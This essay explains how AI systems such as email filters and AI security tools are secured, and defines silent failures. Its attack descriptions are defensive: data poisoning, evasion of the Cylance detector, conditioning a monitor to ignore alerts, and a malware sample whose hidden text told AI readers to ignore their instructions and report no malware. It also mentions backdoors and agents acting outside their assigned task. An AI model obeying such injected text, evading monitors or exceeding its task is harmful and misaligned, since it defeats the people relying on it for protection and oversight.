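# Protecting AI systems themselves, and the problem of silent failures

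## Machine learning components and what their security means

Securing AI means protecting an AI system's data, model, inputs, outputs and surroundings from interference, theft and misuse. It is a branch of computer security, and differs from using AI to protect something else, such as a bank's payment network. The part of the system that needs protection is usually a machine learning component, whose behaviour comes from data instead of instructions written by a programmer. Spam filters, chatbots, face recognition gates at borders and banks' fraud scoring systems all contain one.

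Machine learning components run on ordinary computers, so stolen passwords and unpatched servers endanger them as they do any software. Standards bodies and security agencies argue that these components need further protection. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) attributes the extra exposure to the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning. Much of the case for further protection rests on the claim that these components can suffer what engineers call silent failure, in which they keep producing output that looks normal but is wrong, and no alarm sounds.

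### How a model gets its behaviour

A programmer could write rules by hand for a filter that sorts incoming email into malicious and harmless. In machine learning, the programmer instead writes a formula with adjustable numbers, called the model's parameters or weights, and a training procedure finds their values. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, defines a machine learning model as a mathematical construct that generates a prediction from input data, and training as the process that determines or improves its parameters.

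A toy filter might look at three features of a message, each worth 1 if present and 0 if absent: a link to a newly registered web address (x₁), an attachment that can run code (x₂), and a sender to whom the recipient has written before (x₃). It adds them up with weights,

z = 2.1x₁ + 1.4x₂ − 3.0x₃ − 1.5

and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^−z). A stranger's message with both the link and the attachment gets z = 2.0 and a score of 0.88. The same message from a known correspondent gets z = −1.0 and a score of 0.27. If the filter quarantines everything above 0.5, the stranger's message goes to quarantine and the correspondent's goes to the inbox.

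Training sets those weights. It uses messages that people have labelled 1 for malicious or 0 for harmless, and after each message it changes every weight by η(y − p)x, where y is the label, p the score, x the feature and η a small step size. Suppose the correspondent's message was malicious, because a thief had taken over the account, and the step size is 0.1. The weight on the link rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0.27) = 0.073, from 2.1 to 2.173. If the labeller had mistakenly marked the message harmless, the weight would have fallen to 2.073. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025) similarly describes training as running the model on examples with known answers and adjusting the parameters, repeatedly, until the accuracy is acceptable.

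The procedure does not check whether a label is correct. This is why NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, treats the people who create and label the data as having direct influence over the model's behaviour. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency issued with partner agencies in four countries, concludes that an attacker can manipulate the model's logic by manipulating its data. Real models work the same way but can have billions of weights, and many also learn their own features. When such a model behaves wrongly, there is usually no faulty line of code for an engineer to find.

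Once training ends, the model goes into service, where running it on new input is called inference. In this kind of training, every example is labeled with the right answer, or at least with someone's judgment of it, but the inputs in service have no labels. NIST describes deployment as the stage in which the model receives "new, unlabeled data samples".

A score is therefore a calculated result that nobody has verified. The toy filter gives 0.27 to the message from the known address whether the correspondent or the thief sent it, since all three features are the same in both cases. A language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, produces text instead of a score. Developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of writing, then adjust it using example answers and human preferences. In use, it generates a token, adds it to the text so far,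 and generates another. The result reads like an answer, but no step in that loop checks whether it is true unless the builders add one.

The weights also reflect the world as it was when somebody collected the data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. The email filter would meet it if the company opened an office in a country whose language hardly appeared in the training mail, or if criminals moved from links to QR codes. NSA lists the gradual form, data drift, as a risk only in the last two of its six life-cycle stages, when the system is in use. That makes sense, because the file of weights can stay identical to the last digit while its fit to the world gets worse. ETSI gives a medical illustration: systems that do well in training and testing can do less well with new patients, and one analysis from Korea in 2018 found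 a system agreeing with the medical experts only half the time. (Disagreement with experts is not proof of error, and the figure alone cannot show how much of the gap came from a shift in the data.)

NIST defines an agent as a program that interacts with its environment, receives information and takes self-directed actions towards a goal that someone else has set. A language model on its own only emits text. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in ordinary software that reads this text and carries out anything written as a command, such as a calendar search. Wrong text can therefore lead to wrong actions. The software adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, repeating this loop until the task is finished. The model receives all its input as one stream of text, including the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any web page or email.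 NIST identifies the lack of separate channels for instructions and data as the root of many security problems in these applications.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Computer security traditionally protects three properties, and ETSI describes securing AI as preserving all three throughout a system's life. Confidentiality means that only authorised people have access to information. Integrity means that information, and the methods for processing it, are accurate and complete. Availability means that authorised users can reach and use the system when they need it. The table gives one way the email filter could lose each property.

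| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | An intruder reads the private mail in the training set | Someone inserts messages or changes labels | Someone deletes the data, so the team cannot retrain |
| Weights | A competitor or a criminal copies the model | Someone edits the weights or swaps the file | Someone encrypts the file, so the filter cannot start |
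| Inputs | An eavesdropper reads mail on its way to the filter | A sender rewords a malicious message until it scores low | A flood of messages swamps the filter |
| Outputs | Scores give away how the filter decides | Malicious mail comes out marked harmless | Verdicts come late or not at all |

The cells overlap, because training data can leak through a model's outputs even if nobody breaks into the company's storage. In membership inference, for example, an attacker queries a model to work out whether a particular record was in its training set. NIST warns that protecting the data cryptographically during training does not rule out such leaks afterwards.

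Integrity is the security property that causes the most trouble. In its older sense, it means that nobody has improperly modified or destroyed anything, and engineers have good tools for checking that. NSA recommends checksums and cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that change if the file changes. But an attacker who rewords a message until a filter lets it through changes neither the model's weights nor its code, and the message arrives exactly as it was sent. ETSI concedes that in such an attack the system "simply behaves as it should", yet it lists the attack among the threats to integrity. NIST instead defines an integrity violation by its effect, as an attacker forcing the system to perform badly against its intended objectives and produce the output the attacker wants. That definition fits machine learning better, but a hash can't show whether a filter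 is meeting its objectives. To check that, someone has to know which messages were really malicious.

ETSI and NIST also differ on what counts as a loss of availability. ETSI includes some poisoning attacks (tampering with the training data) when they lead to wrong results, reasoning that the user no longer has the function they needed. NIST includes only disruptions of timely and reliable access. NIST's narrower definition is more useful here because it distinguishes a missing answer from a wrong one.

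### From data collection to update

ETSI divides the life of a model into nine stages and the NSA into six, but five are enough for the email filter.

The first stage is data collection, in which the makers gather old mail and pay people to label it. This creates a store of private correspondence that attackers may want to steal and a set of labels they may want to corrupt. Careless collection also introduces errors. ETSI considers deliberate poisoning very hard to detect at this stage because training sets are large and often come from many sources. NCSC suggests having several people label each item and, where vetting is impractical, never letting one labeller handle a large share of the set. NSA adds digital signatures and an append-only record of changes. These measures are sensible, but a signature proves only that nobody altered the file after signing, not that the labels were correct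 when it was signed.

Training brings together data, outside software libraries and often a pre-trained model from another organisation in one place, which NCSC calls a high-value target. An attacker might alter the data, the labels, the weights, the training code or even, as NIST mentions, the random number generator. Starting from another organisation's model saves a great deal of money, but the new model can inherit the old one's weaknesses. An attacker can also steal information during training, and ETSI describes one using spare bits in the weights to smuggle it out.

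The filter's published accuracy comes from testing. The makers hold back part of the labelled mail, run the finished filter on it and count the mistakes. If it catches 98 of every 100 malicious messages in the held-back set, they report a catch rate of 98%. That figure describes the filter's performance on those old messages, so an insider who quietly removed the hardest examples would raise it without changing the filter. Testing can also miss tampering with the model itself. ETSI describes a tampered learning algorithm that produces a model with wrong results on chosen inputs and correct results on the customer's test set. There are often too many possible inputs to check them all.

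Once the filter is deployed, anyone can send it an email, so attackers routinely supply part of its input. If the company ships the model on devices it does not control, somebody may copy the weights. Attackers who cannot get the file may still be able to send the model many queries and train an imitation on its replies. ETSI cites researchers who showed in 2016 that they could effectively reproduce a model's functionality this way. A criminal can practise attacks on the imitation in private.

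Updating the filter takes it back to the start of its lifecycle. Many email services let users report that a quarantined message was harmless, and a service may use those reports in the next round of training. An attacker with enough accounts could skew that training with false reports. NSA therefore asks for renewed verification each time new data or user feedback enters the model, and wants that feedback handled as securely as the original training data. Replacement weights need similar care, since they can change the filter's behaviour while the program around it stays the same. The final stage in ETSI's baseline standard is the disposal of data and models, because an old model may still hold traces of the mail it was trained on.

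### Twenty misses or twenty-five

Email filters were among the earliest targets of these attacks. According to NIST, work on messages crafted to fool machine-learned spam filters dates to 2004, and work on corrupting such a filter's training data dates to 2008. Email filters also make the central difficulty easy to illustrate with numbers, and the figures that follow are invented.

A company's filter processes 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. It catches 98% of the malicious ones, so even when it works to specification, it stops 980 and lets 20 through to people's inboxes.

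Now an attacker finds a way to lower the catch rate to 97.5%, so the filter stops 975 malicious messages and misses 25. That is a quarter more misses than the day before, but every dashboard looks the same. The servers are running, the scores arrive on time, the error log is empty and the quarantine fills at about its usual pace. An attacker targeting one clerk in the finance department may need only one message to get through.

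The number of misses would reveal the change, but the filter cannot supply it. The filter let those 25 messages through because it scored them as harmless, so in its records they look like any other harmless mail. NCSC gives designers the general advice to plan how they would identify a jump in the error rate, and adds that they cannot rely on the model to do it. The company's monitoring readings are all normal even though the filter has become worse, so the company needs another way to detect the decline.

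## Protecting AI, defending with AI and defending against AI

The company with the email filter relies on it to protect staff, but also has to protect the filter. If the criminals who write the malicious mail use AI, the company has to defend against that too. All three jobs can be called AI security, but they differ in what the defender is protecting, from whom, and what role the AI plays.

| | What the defender protects | From whom | Role of the AI |
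|---|---|---|---|
| Securing AI | An AI system: its data, model, inputs, outputs and surroundings | Anyone who would interfere with it, steal it or misuse it, with or without AI of their own | The thing under protection |
| Defending with AI | Something else, such as a mailbox or a payment network | Any attacker | The defender's tool |
| Defending against AI | People and systems, which may use no AI at all | Attackers who use AI | The attacker's tool |

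A single attack can involve AI in all three roles. Suppose a criminal has a chatbot write a fraudulent message to a company, and the company's AI filter scores it as harmless. The chatbot is the attacker's tool, and the filter is both the defender's tool and a target. Imagining the attack without one of these systems helps show which job a given measure belongs to. If the criminal had written the message by hand, the filter would have been just as exposed, so making the filter harder to fool is protecting AI. If the company had no filter, its finance clerk would still face more convincing fraud because of the chatbot, so teaching the clerk to phone a supplier before paying a new account is defending against AI.

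### Three versions of the same division

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) made these distinctions when it set up a group on securing AI, which first met on 23 October 2019. In a letter to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, ETSI (2019) listed three aspects of the group's work: securing AI where it is "a component in the system that needs defending", mitigating AI where it is the problem, and using AI to strengthen other security measures. The group's name fits only the first aspect, and two of the three projects agreed at the first meeting also focused on it. One dealt with the supply of training data and the other with security testing of AI components. The third project, a catalogue of threats, was to treat AI as system, attacker and defender. ETSI warned that testers would struggle because they do not know all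 the correct results in advance.

An ETSI technical committee now does this work. Its page, ETSI's *TC SAI*, lists the same three aspects and adds a fourth, the societal security and safety of AI. In January 2026 ETSI announced EN 304 223, a standard that sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It falls under the aspect of securing AI.

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, divided the subject in almost the same way in *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), distinguishing cybersecurity for AI, AI to support cybersecurity, and malicious use of AI.

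The most detailed version comes from NIST. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft numbered IR 8596, calls the three areas Secure, Defend and Thwart. Secure covers AI systems of any type, their supply chains, and the other systems and data they rely on. Defend covers using AI in security work, such as finding the real threats among thousands of alerts, and the difficulties that come with it. Thwart covers attacks that AI makes faster, easier to launch and more adaptable, such as fraud with faked audio or video.

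The draft builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of 106 outcomes that a security programme should achieve, from keeping an inventory of hardware to recovering after an attack. For each outcome, Megas and colleagues give advice on all three areas and propose a priority from 1 (high) to 3 ("foundational"). Where they found nothing specific to AI, they write that standard cybersecurity practices apply. When NIST released the draft in December 2025, Cuthill said that every organisation would eventually have to deal with all three areas.

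NIST has not finished the profile, so the details below come from a draft that may still change. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Project Overview* reports more than 1,400 of them in 144 submissions. Some asked for clearer descriptions of the three areas and how they relate. NIST held three working sessions in April and May and had planned a fuller public draft for 2026, but the project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, still gives the status as "Reviewing Comments". The new name reflects the Trump administration's habit of calling AI "super intelligence", according to *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, a report by the government technology news site MeriTalk.

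### Advice that appears only under Secure

The three areas overlap, but some of the AI-specific advice under Secure has no counterpart under Defend. For example, under Secure, Megas and colleagues give top priority to managing systems and data throughout their life cycles. They warn that bad data can spread from one system to the next, particularly where a system makes automated decisions or supplies training data to others. Under Defend, they give the same outcome priority 3 and note that standard practices apply.

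Changes to a system get similar treatment. Under Secure the draft contains a warning that even a small change to a model may bring risks nobody can know in advance, and that the only way to learn the effect may be to make the change and test the result. Under Defend, again, standard practices apply. (Advice for all three areas does tell organisations to log changes to the models in their defensive tools, so the subject isn't missing altogether.)

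A third example is the data inventory. Under Secure, Megas and colleagues want a record of where training data came from and of every transformation applied to it during training, since an unexplained change could indicate poisoning. The advice under Defend is mostly about using AI to find and label the organisation's data, and it includes no matching request to record changes to the defensive model's own training data.

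An AI malware detector also learns from data, and updating it can also have unforeseen effects. These gaps are harmless only if the people running the detector know that Secure applies to it too. That is clearly the intention, because Secure covers every AI system, but the draft puts a good deal of advice on protecting defensive tools under Defend. For example, Megas and colleagues recommend human checks and confidence thresholds there to guard AI defences against manipulation, and tell buyers to make vendors disclose the scope of a tool's model and data. The Secure entries for the same two outcomes are about knowing which business functions rely on AI and treating data as part of the supply chain, so someone who owns an AI detector has to read both columns.

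### When the defensive tool is the target

The best-known attack on such a detector dates from 2019. Cylance, which BlackBerry had recently bought, sold an antivirus product in which a machine learning model scored files as malicious or harmless. Researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security firm, found that the model relied too heavily on features typical of a particular video game. They reported that when they added harmless text from the game to a sample of 384 malicious files, the model scored close to 90% of them as safe. The files still worked as malware. BlackBerry Cylance replied that the method defeated one component of the product in certain circumstances, and issued a fix.

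This was both a failure to secure AI, for Cylance, and a weakness in defending with AI, for its customers, since the files that got through would have damaged their computers. Only Cylance could repair the model, but customers could add a second layer of protection or rely less on the score. Defending against AI is barely relevant here, because the researchers needed no AI to write the added text.

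Megas and colleagues describe another way to disable a detector, this time as a hypothetical. Some organisations let a model that monitors their network keep learning from daily traffic. An attacker could work out what triggers its alerts and do that repeatedly without damaging anything. Staff would find nothing wrong each time, so the model would learn to treat the pattern as a false alarm and eventually stop alerting them. The attacker could then use the same pattern in a real attack. They recommend either forbidding such continuous learning or checking the data before the model learns from it. They put this advice under Defend, but it is plainly a case of securing AI because it protects the model's training.

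AI assistants that triage security alerts are also exposed to indirect prompt injection. They have to read file names, log entries and emails, some of which attackers write. Because a language model has no separate channel for its real instructions, an attacker can hide false ones in that text, and the model may follow them. In June 2025 the security company Check Point described a malware sample whose author had tried this. The file contained text instructing any AI that read it to disregard its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point gave the sample to two OpenAI models, and neither obeyed. The result is somewhat reassuring, but a test of two models on one crude sample is little evidence of how models will handle other attempts.

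A defensive AI tool can need protection even if it never sees an attacker's text, because defenders may put sensitive information into it. In August 2026 NIST published a draft guide to using generative AI to review an organisation's security against the Cybersecurity Framework. MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments* reports that in one of the guide's example uses, the AI compiles policies and interview notes into a profile of the organisation's current state, including gaps that an attacker could exploit. NIST therefore tells users to check the tool's settings for data retention, training, access and confidentiality before they submit anything sensitive.

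### A stolen model has two sets of victims

Suppose thieves copy the weights of a capable language model, strip out its safeguards and use it to write fraudulent messages to people who have never heard of its maker. The maker was responsible for protecting the weights, which is part of securing AI. Dealing with the messages is defending against AI, and that falls to the people who receive them. They can train their staff and tighten their payment checks, but they have no say in how well the maker protects the weights, and the maker cannot recall a stolen copy.

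The maker pays the whole cost of guarding the weights, while outsiders suffer part of the harm if that protection fails. A maker that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to spend too little on security, which is one reason for governments to take an interest in securing AI even where the maker seems content with the risk.

Guidance on protecting the data centres where companies train and run AI models is beginning to appear. NIST's draft SP 800-239 analyses threats to these centres, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. The draft treats security as a responsibility shared by the centre's operator, its tenants and the models' owners, though most of the measures it discusses fall to operators. It is voluntary, but the commentary notes that earlier NIST publications have been reflected in contracts and regulators' expectations.

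Misuse by a paying customer also involves both protecting AI and defending against it. If someone gets a company's chatbot to write a fraudulent email, the company has to secure its chatbot and the recipient has to defend against an AI-written fraud, although nobody has stolen anything.

### Attackers, accidents and training

AI safety, in the broad sense, is the effort to keep AI systems from doing harm, whatever the cause. Securing AI is the part that deals with people who try to make a system fail, steal it or misuse it. When the filter's misses rose from 20 a day to 25, the company could not tell from the count alone whether someone had caused the increase deliberately. A criminal may have submitted false reports, or a new office abroad may have begun sending mail in a language unfamiliar to the filter. The makers may also have trained the filter to avoid user complaints, in which case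 it could have learned to let doubtful messages through, because people complain more often about lost mail than about malicious mail they never recognised.

The repairs differ, though. NIST's *Reflections from the First Cyber AI Profile Workshop* reports that participants at the 2025 meeting wanted response plans that distinguish attacks on models from ordinary security incidents, for example by going back to the last known-good version of a model after poisoning. That would help against the false reports, but not with the foreign mail, which the older version understands no better, or with the complaints if the makers had trained every version the same way. Once the company has added enough examples of the new language, that problem is likely to stay solved for a while, but a criminal who loses one route will look for another.

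NIST is making a similar distinction in its guidance on incidents. MeriTalk reports that after a workshop with more than 400 participants, the agency began considering a two-part guide, with one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and the other for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The reasoning is that a technically secure system can still do harm through a wrong output or an unsafe decision. Misuse fits awkwardly in the second part, because a person is behind it, as with an attack. NIST also plans separate principles for cases where highly capable agents act outside their assigned task during training or evaluation. If such an agent broke into another organisation's computers, the victim would be defending against AI even though no person had ordered the attack.

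Megas and colleagues place everything beyond cybersecurity outside the profile's scope, yet the NIST overview lists model drift and inaccurate results among the challenges that Secure addresses, and neither needs an attacker. There is a practical case for including them, because whoever first notices the extra misses does not yet know the cause, and failures with and without an attacker call for much the same monitoring. Grouping them becomes a mistake if investigators stop at the first innocent explanation, because an attacker would benefit from having the damage attributed to drift.

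### One priority for several jobs

Security chiefs told NIST that current operations already kept them fully occupied and that they could use help setting priorities. The draft assigns priority numbers to help them, but for some outcomes the numbers vary sharply between areas. Handling reports of newly discovered vulnerabilities gets priority 3 under Secure and Defend but priority 1 under Thwart, on the ground that AI lets attackers exploit such weaknesses quickly and at scale. An organisation with a single budget line for AI security would have to choose one number, which would be wrong for at least one area.

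Readers found even the separate numbers confusing. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the April working session records requests to explain what it means when one outcome has different priorities in different areas. It also identifies an ambiguity found only in Defend, where the draft lists both opportunities to use AI and risks of using it. For example, compliance with legal requirements has priority 1 under Defend, and the entry covers both AI that could speed up audits and the duty to handle personal data in security logs lawfully. A manager can't tell from the number whether to buy a tool or restrict one. NIST thinks only the risks should count towards a priority.

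NIST would prefer to drop the priorities altogether. They could clash with those in other NIST profiles, they would date quickly, and what matters most to a hospital may matter less to a shop. NIST adds that organisations may use the profile to justify requests for resources, so a low priority could undermine a request for something the organisation badly needs. These are good reasons, but security chiefs would lose the help they had asked for. It might be better to keep the priorities for Secure and Thwart and to separate the risks from the opportunities under Defend, where the priorities are hardest to interpret.

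The evidence here consists of practitioners' complaints about a draft, and NIST does not report a company that suffered a breach because it had merged the three jobs. Participants in the 2025 working sessions on Secure also described a tension between the push to adopt AI quickly and uncertainty over who was responsible for its risks. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the May session attributes part of the difficulty to the fact that managing AI assets takes different expertise from traditional cybersecurity, which an existing security team may not have.

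NIST proposes to name the roles of developer, deployer, governance and end user, so that somebody is explicitly responsible for the risk in the model itself and incident plans cover its failures. It concedes that assigning a role to each of the 106 outcomes might add needless complexity, because job titles vary between organisations. Even without those assignments, naming the roles would help with a product like Cylance's, by making the developer responsible for repairing the model and the company that deployed it responsible for deciding how far to trust its verdicts.

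## What counts as a silent failure

Developers and deployers can divide responsibility for a failure only once somebody has noticed it. Nobody noticed when the email filter's misses rose from 20 a day to 25, and many writers on machine learning would call that a silent failure. Engineers who build fault-tolerant computers use the same phrase for nearly the opposite. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the vocabulary of that older field, which was developed through committee work that began in 1980. The terms are useful for machine learning too, because they separate the cause of a problem from its effects.

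### From fault to failure

In this vocabulary, a failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of the error.

The toy email filter can show all three. It gave a weight of 2.1 to a link to a newly registered address and quarantined any message that scored above 0.5. Suppose careless labelling has lowered that weight to 1.4. The low weight is a fault. Avižienis and colleagues would call it dormant until a message with such a link arrives, because it has no effect before then. Then a stranger sends a malicious message with both the link and an attachment. The filter scores it 0.79 instead of 0.88, which is an error, but the score is still above 0.5, so the message goes to quarantine. The next malicious message has only the link. It scores 0.48 instead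 of 0.65, so the filter delivers it to the inbox, which is a failure.

The chain extends both before and after the filter. The low weight came from a failure in the labelling, and the message in the inbox is now a fault in the company's payment process that may lead a clerk to pay a false invoice.

Avižienis and colleagues judge whether a system has failed by its intended purpose, even if the written specification says something else. By that standard, a filter fooled by a reworded message has failed, even though it ran exactly as built.

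### Silent and fail-silent

In a content failure, the system delivers wrong information, and in a timing failure, it delivers information too early or too late. When both content and timing are wrong, the service has either halted or become erratic. Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" only for a halt in which the system delivers nothing, as when a computer on a network stops sending messages.

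They treat detectability separately. A failure is signalled if a mechanism in the system checks the service, finds it wrong and warns the user, and unsignalled otherwise. The checking mechanism can also fail, by raising a false alarm or missing a real problem. The table applies both distinctions to the filter.

| | Signalled | Unsignalled |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | The filter stops and staff get an alert | The filter stops, mail waits in a queue and nobody gets an alert |
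| Content failure | The filter passes a malicious message with a notice that its scan was incomplete | The filter passes a malicious message as harmless |

Writers on machine learning usually use "silent failure" to mean an unsignalled content failure. In the 2004 paper, a "silent failure" is a kind of halt, with or without an alert. The related term "fail-silent" is even easier to misread because it describes a desirable property. To an acceptable extent, a fail-silent system fails only by going silent, so it gives no answer instead of a wrong one. A company worried about silent failures in the machine learning sense would therefore want a fail-silent filter.

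A similar property is called "fail-stop". A fail-stop processor halts automatically after any internal failure, before the effects become visible (Schlichting and Schneider, *Fail-Stop Processors*, 1983). *Byzantine Generals in Action* (Schneider, 1984) adds that other processors must be able to detect the halt and read the storage that holds the unfinished work, so that they can take over.

Schneider also shows how to approximate a fail-stop processor. Several processors run the same program, and the storage compares what they try to write. If they disagree, the whole group halts and a stored variable records the failure. No finite amount of hardware can make the approximation perfect, but with k + 1 processors it works as long as no more than k fail.

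The comparison relies on the processors breaking independently. Ten copies of the email filter with the same low weight would all give the malicious message 0.48, so the comparison would find no difference and the group would keep running. Avižienis and colleagues write more generally that identical copies don't protect against reproducible faults introduced during development, and that engineers need separately designed versions for those faults.

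*Robust Assertions and Fail-Bounded Behavior*, by Prata, Rela and colleagues, shows how one type of fault can lead to several of these outcomes. In each of 2,809 runs, the researchers flipped a single random bit in a computer while it multiplied two 200-by-200 matrices. The answer was still correct in 45.7% of the runs. The computer detected an error and produced no answer in 21.5%, and crashed in 2.3%. In the remaining 30.5% it delivered a wrong matrix without warning, although some of those were off by less than a tolerance the researchers had set. They then added a checksum test, which uses the fact that the rows and columns of a correct product must add up to predictable totals. With the test, wrong answers outside the tolerance fell from 25.9% of runs to 1.8%.

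These percentages describe injected hardware faults in one program, so they don't measure how often a trained model fails silently. The checksum works because every correct answer must have a certain arithmetic property, but no similar calculation can confirm that an email is harmless.

### When users and monitors disagree

A signal can also reach some people and miss others. In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) found this repeatedly in incidents at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In their model, applications use a system, and an observer inside the system gathers information about its health. A gray failure occurs when at least one application finds the system unhealthy while the observer finds it healthy. They call this mismatch differential observability.

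In one type of incident, virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent) had severe network problems, caused for example by a faulty driver. The monitoring service detected no problem because it received each machine's heartbeat, a regular message confirming that the machine is running, by a route that avoided the broken connection. Repairs began only after a customer complained.

Huang and colleagues distinguish four cases by whether the application and the observer each detect a problem. If both do, as in a crash, repair will soon follow. If only the observer does, it can fix the problem before anyone is affected. If only the application does, the problem is a gray failure. If neither does, Huang and colleagues conclude that there is no failure.

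That last conclusion is reasonable for a network, where an application that can't connect will detect the failure, but it doesn't hold for machine learning. If the clerk trusts a malicious message, the output is wrong even though the clerk notices nothing and the filter's dashboard looks normal. A definition of silent failure therefore has to separate whether an output is wrong from whether anyone has noticed.

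Another difference is that a filter can misjudge mail for years without crashing. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, describe gray failures that worsen until the system goes down, at which point even a poor observer notices. Their example is a memory leak, in which a program gradually uses up the computer's memory.

### A working definition

Machine learning researchers define silent failures in different ways. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) defines one as a wrong prediction with a high confidence score, so both the classifier and the score meant to expose its mistakes have failed. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that repair software. It counts a repair as a possible silent failure if the code parses and passes its functional tests but a later security check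 flags it. The researchers then review the repair by hand. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), a study of one personal-assistant system, includes any failure whose error signal never reaches a human in a form they can act on.

Wu's definition is the broadest. In the follow-up study, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026), 16 of 24 labelled incidents left no content for a user to read, for instance because a process had died or nobody had deployed a component. Bungert and colleagues and Bai and colleagues require an output, but each defines silence relative to one set of checks.

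A more general definition can keep the requirement for an output and leave the observer open. A failure is silent, for a given observer and a time limit t, if it meets three conditions:

1. The output is wrong, judged against what the system is for.
2. It arrives in the same form as a correct output would.
3. No signal that it is wrong reaches the observer within time t. The observer may be a person or a mechanism, but must be able to act on the signal.

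The detection delay is the time from the start of a failure until someone able to act on it knows of it. If D is the delay for the observer in question, the third condition is D > t.

The second condition excludes most dead processes, but not all. Some mail servers deliver messages unscanned if the filter crashes. The recipient can't tell an unscanned message from one that the filter judged harmless. The filter has halted, but the mail system as a whole has delivered a wrong answer in the normal form. Whether an event is a halt or a content failure can therefore depend on where one draws the system's boundary.

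Being able to act means different things for different people, and each has a different deadline.

| Observer | Possible action | Sensible time limit |
|---|---|---|
| User: the clerk who gets the message | Refuse to pay the invoice | Until the payment |
| Operator: the company's security staff | Remove copies from other inboxes | Until colleagues open them |
| Developer: the makers of the filter | Correct the labels and retrain | Until the next version ships |

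Suppose the false invoice arrives at 9:00, the clerk pays it at 9:30, and the real supplier phones at 14:00 to say that the bank details are wrong. The detection delay is five hours. If the aim was to prevent the payment, t was thirty minutes, so the failure was silent. If the bank can still recall the money until 17:00, t for that purpose is eight hours, so the failure was not silent. The security staff may not hear about it until the next day, and the makers of the filter may never hear about it.

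The choice of observer also matters in a case that Bai and colleagues describe. An agent had to repair code that ran commands built from outside input, which let an attacker insert commands. It added a length check and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The repair passed the tests because they used only harmless inputs, but a security scanner then flagged it. This failure is silent for a team that relies only on the tests, but not for one that also runs the scanner before release and reads the result.

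Two methods of scoring confidence can give the same prediction different scores. Bungert and colleagues show an image from a clinic outside the training data that the model misclassified. One method gave the prediction a low score, which caught the failure, while another gave it a high score.

Whether a failure was silent depends on who was observing and how long they had to notice it. A shorter time limit makes more failures count as silent, so a critic could include almost all of them by setting the limit close to zero, while a vendor could exclude almost all of them by allowing a year. The fairest limit is the last moment when action would still have prevented the harm, though people may disagree about when that was.

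### Six hard cases

**A fabricated citation.** A chatbot refers a reader to a court judgment that doesn't exist. The reader could look it up in a minute, but nothing distinguishes the invented citation from a real one. The failure is silent for readers who rely on the citation unchecked, but not for a reader who looks it up first, because the check supplies the missing signal. How easy the check was may affect who deserves the blame, but not whether the failure was silent.

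If a model misreads a scan with a confidence of only 0.55 and the doctor's screen shows the diagnosis without that score, the failure is silent for the doctor. Bungert and colleagues would not call it silent, because the low score could have exposed it. Their definition suits a comparison of scoring methods, but a hospital needs to know whether the warning reaches anyone. If the hospital's software sent every case below 0.7 to a second doctor in time to correct it, the same wrong diagnosis would no longer be a silent failure.

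**A warning logged but never read.** In Wu's assistant system, one component could not find a file it needed and ran without its usual filter for five days. It logged the problem, but nobody read the log. Avižienis and colleagues would say the system had detected an error, because it produced a message about it. But they call a failure signalled only when the warning appears where users receive the service, and a log file is usually somewhere else. Any wrong output during those five days was a silent failure for the operator. An alert among thousands of false ones may be no better, unless someone notices it in time.

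**A decline spread over months.** Suppose the email filter misses 20 malicious messages a day in January, and the daily number rises by one each month, reaching 25 in June. Each missed message is a failure for its recipient, but the company accepted 20 a day when it bought the filter. Avižienis and colleagues call it a dependability failure when service failures become more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. If the company's limit is 24 a day, the dependability failure begins in June. If the company discovers it during a yearly review in December, the detection delay is six months. Without an agreed limit, the failure has no starting date, so nobody can measure the delay.

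**People may dispute whether an output is correct.** Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures can be "subjective and disputable" and may need judgment to identify. In one of the datasets that Bungert and colleagues use, four raters had scored lung nodules (small growths) for malignancy from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a nodule as malignant if the average was above 2. A nodule with four scores of 2 is therefore benign, but changing one score to 3 would make it malignant and could turn a correct prediction into a failure. The first condition of the definition therefore needs a test oracle, which is a procedure for deciding whether an output is correct. Where experts reject the oracle, reporting a disagreement is more accurate than reporting a silent failure.

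A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Until the trigger appears, the backdoor is a dormant fault, and the model's outputs may all be correct, so there is no failure. It is still a serious security problem, and a count of failures would miss it. The first wrong output after the trigger is a failure, and it is silent if no signal reaches anyone in time.

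### Hallucination, miscalibration, distribution shift and deception

Several other problems often accompany silent failure, and people sometimes use the terms interchangeably, but each of these problems can occur on its own.

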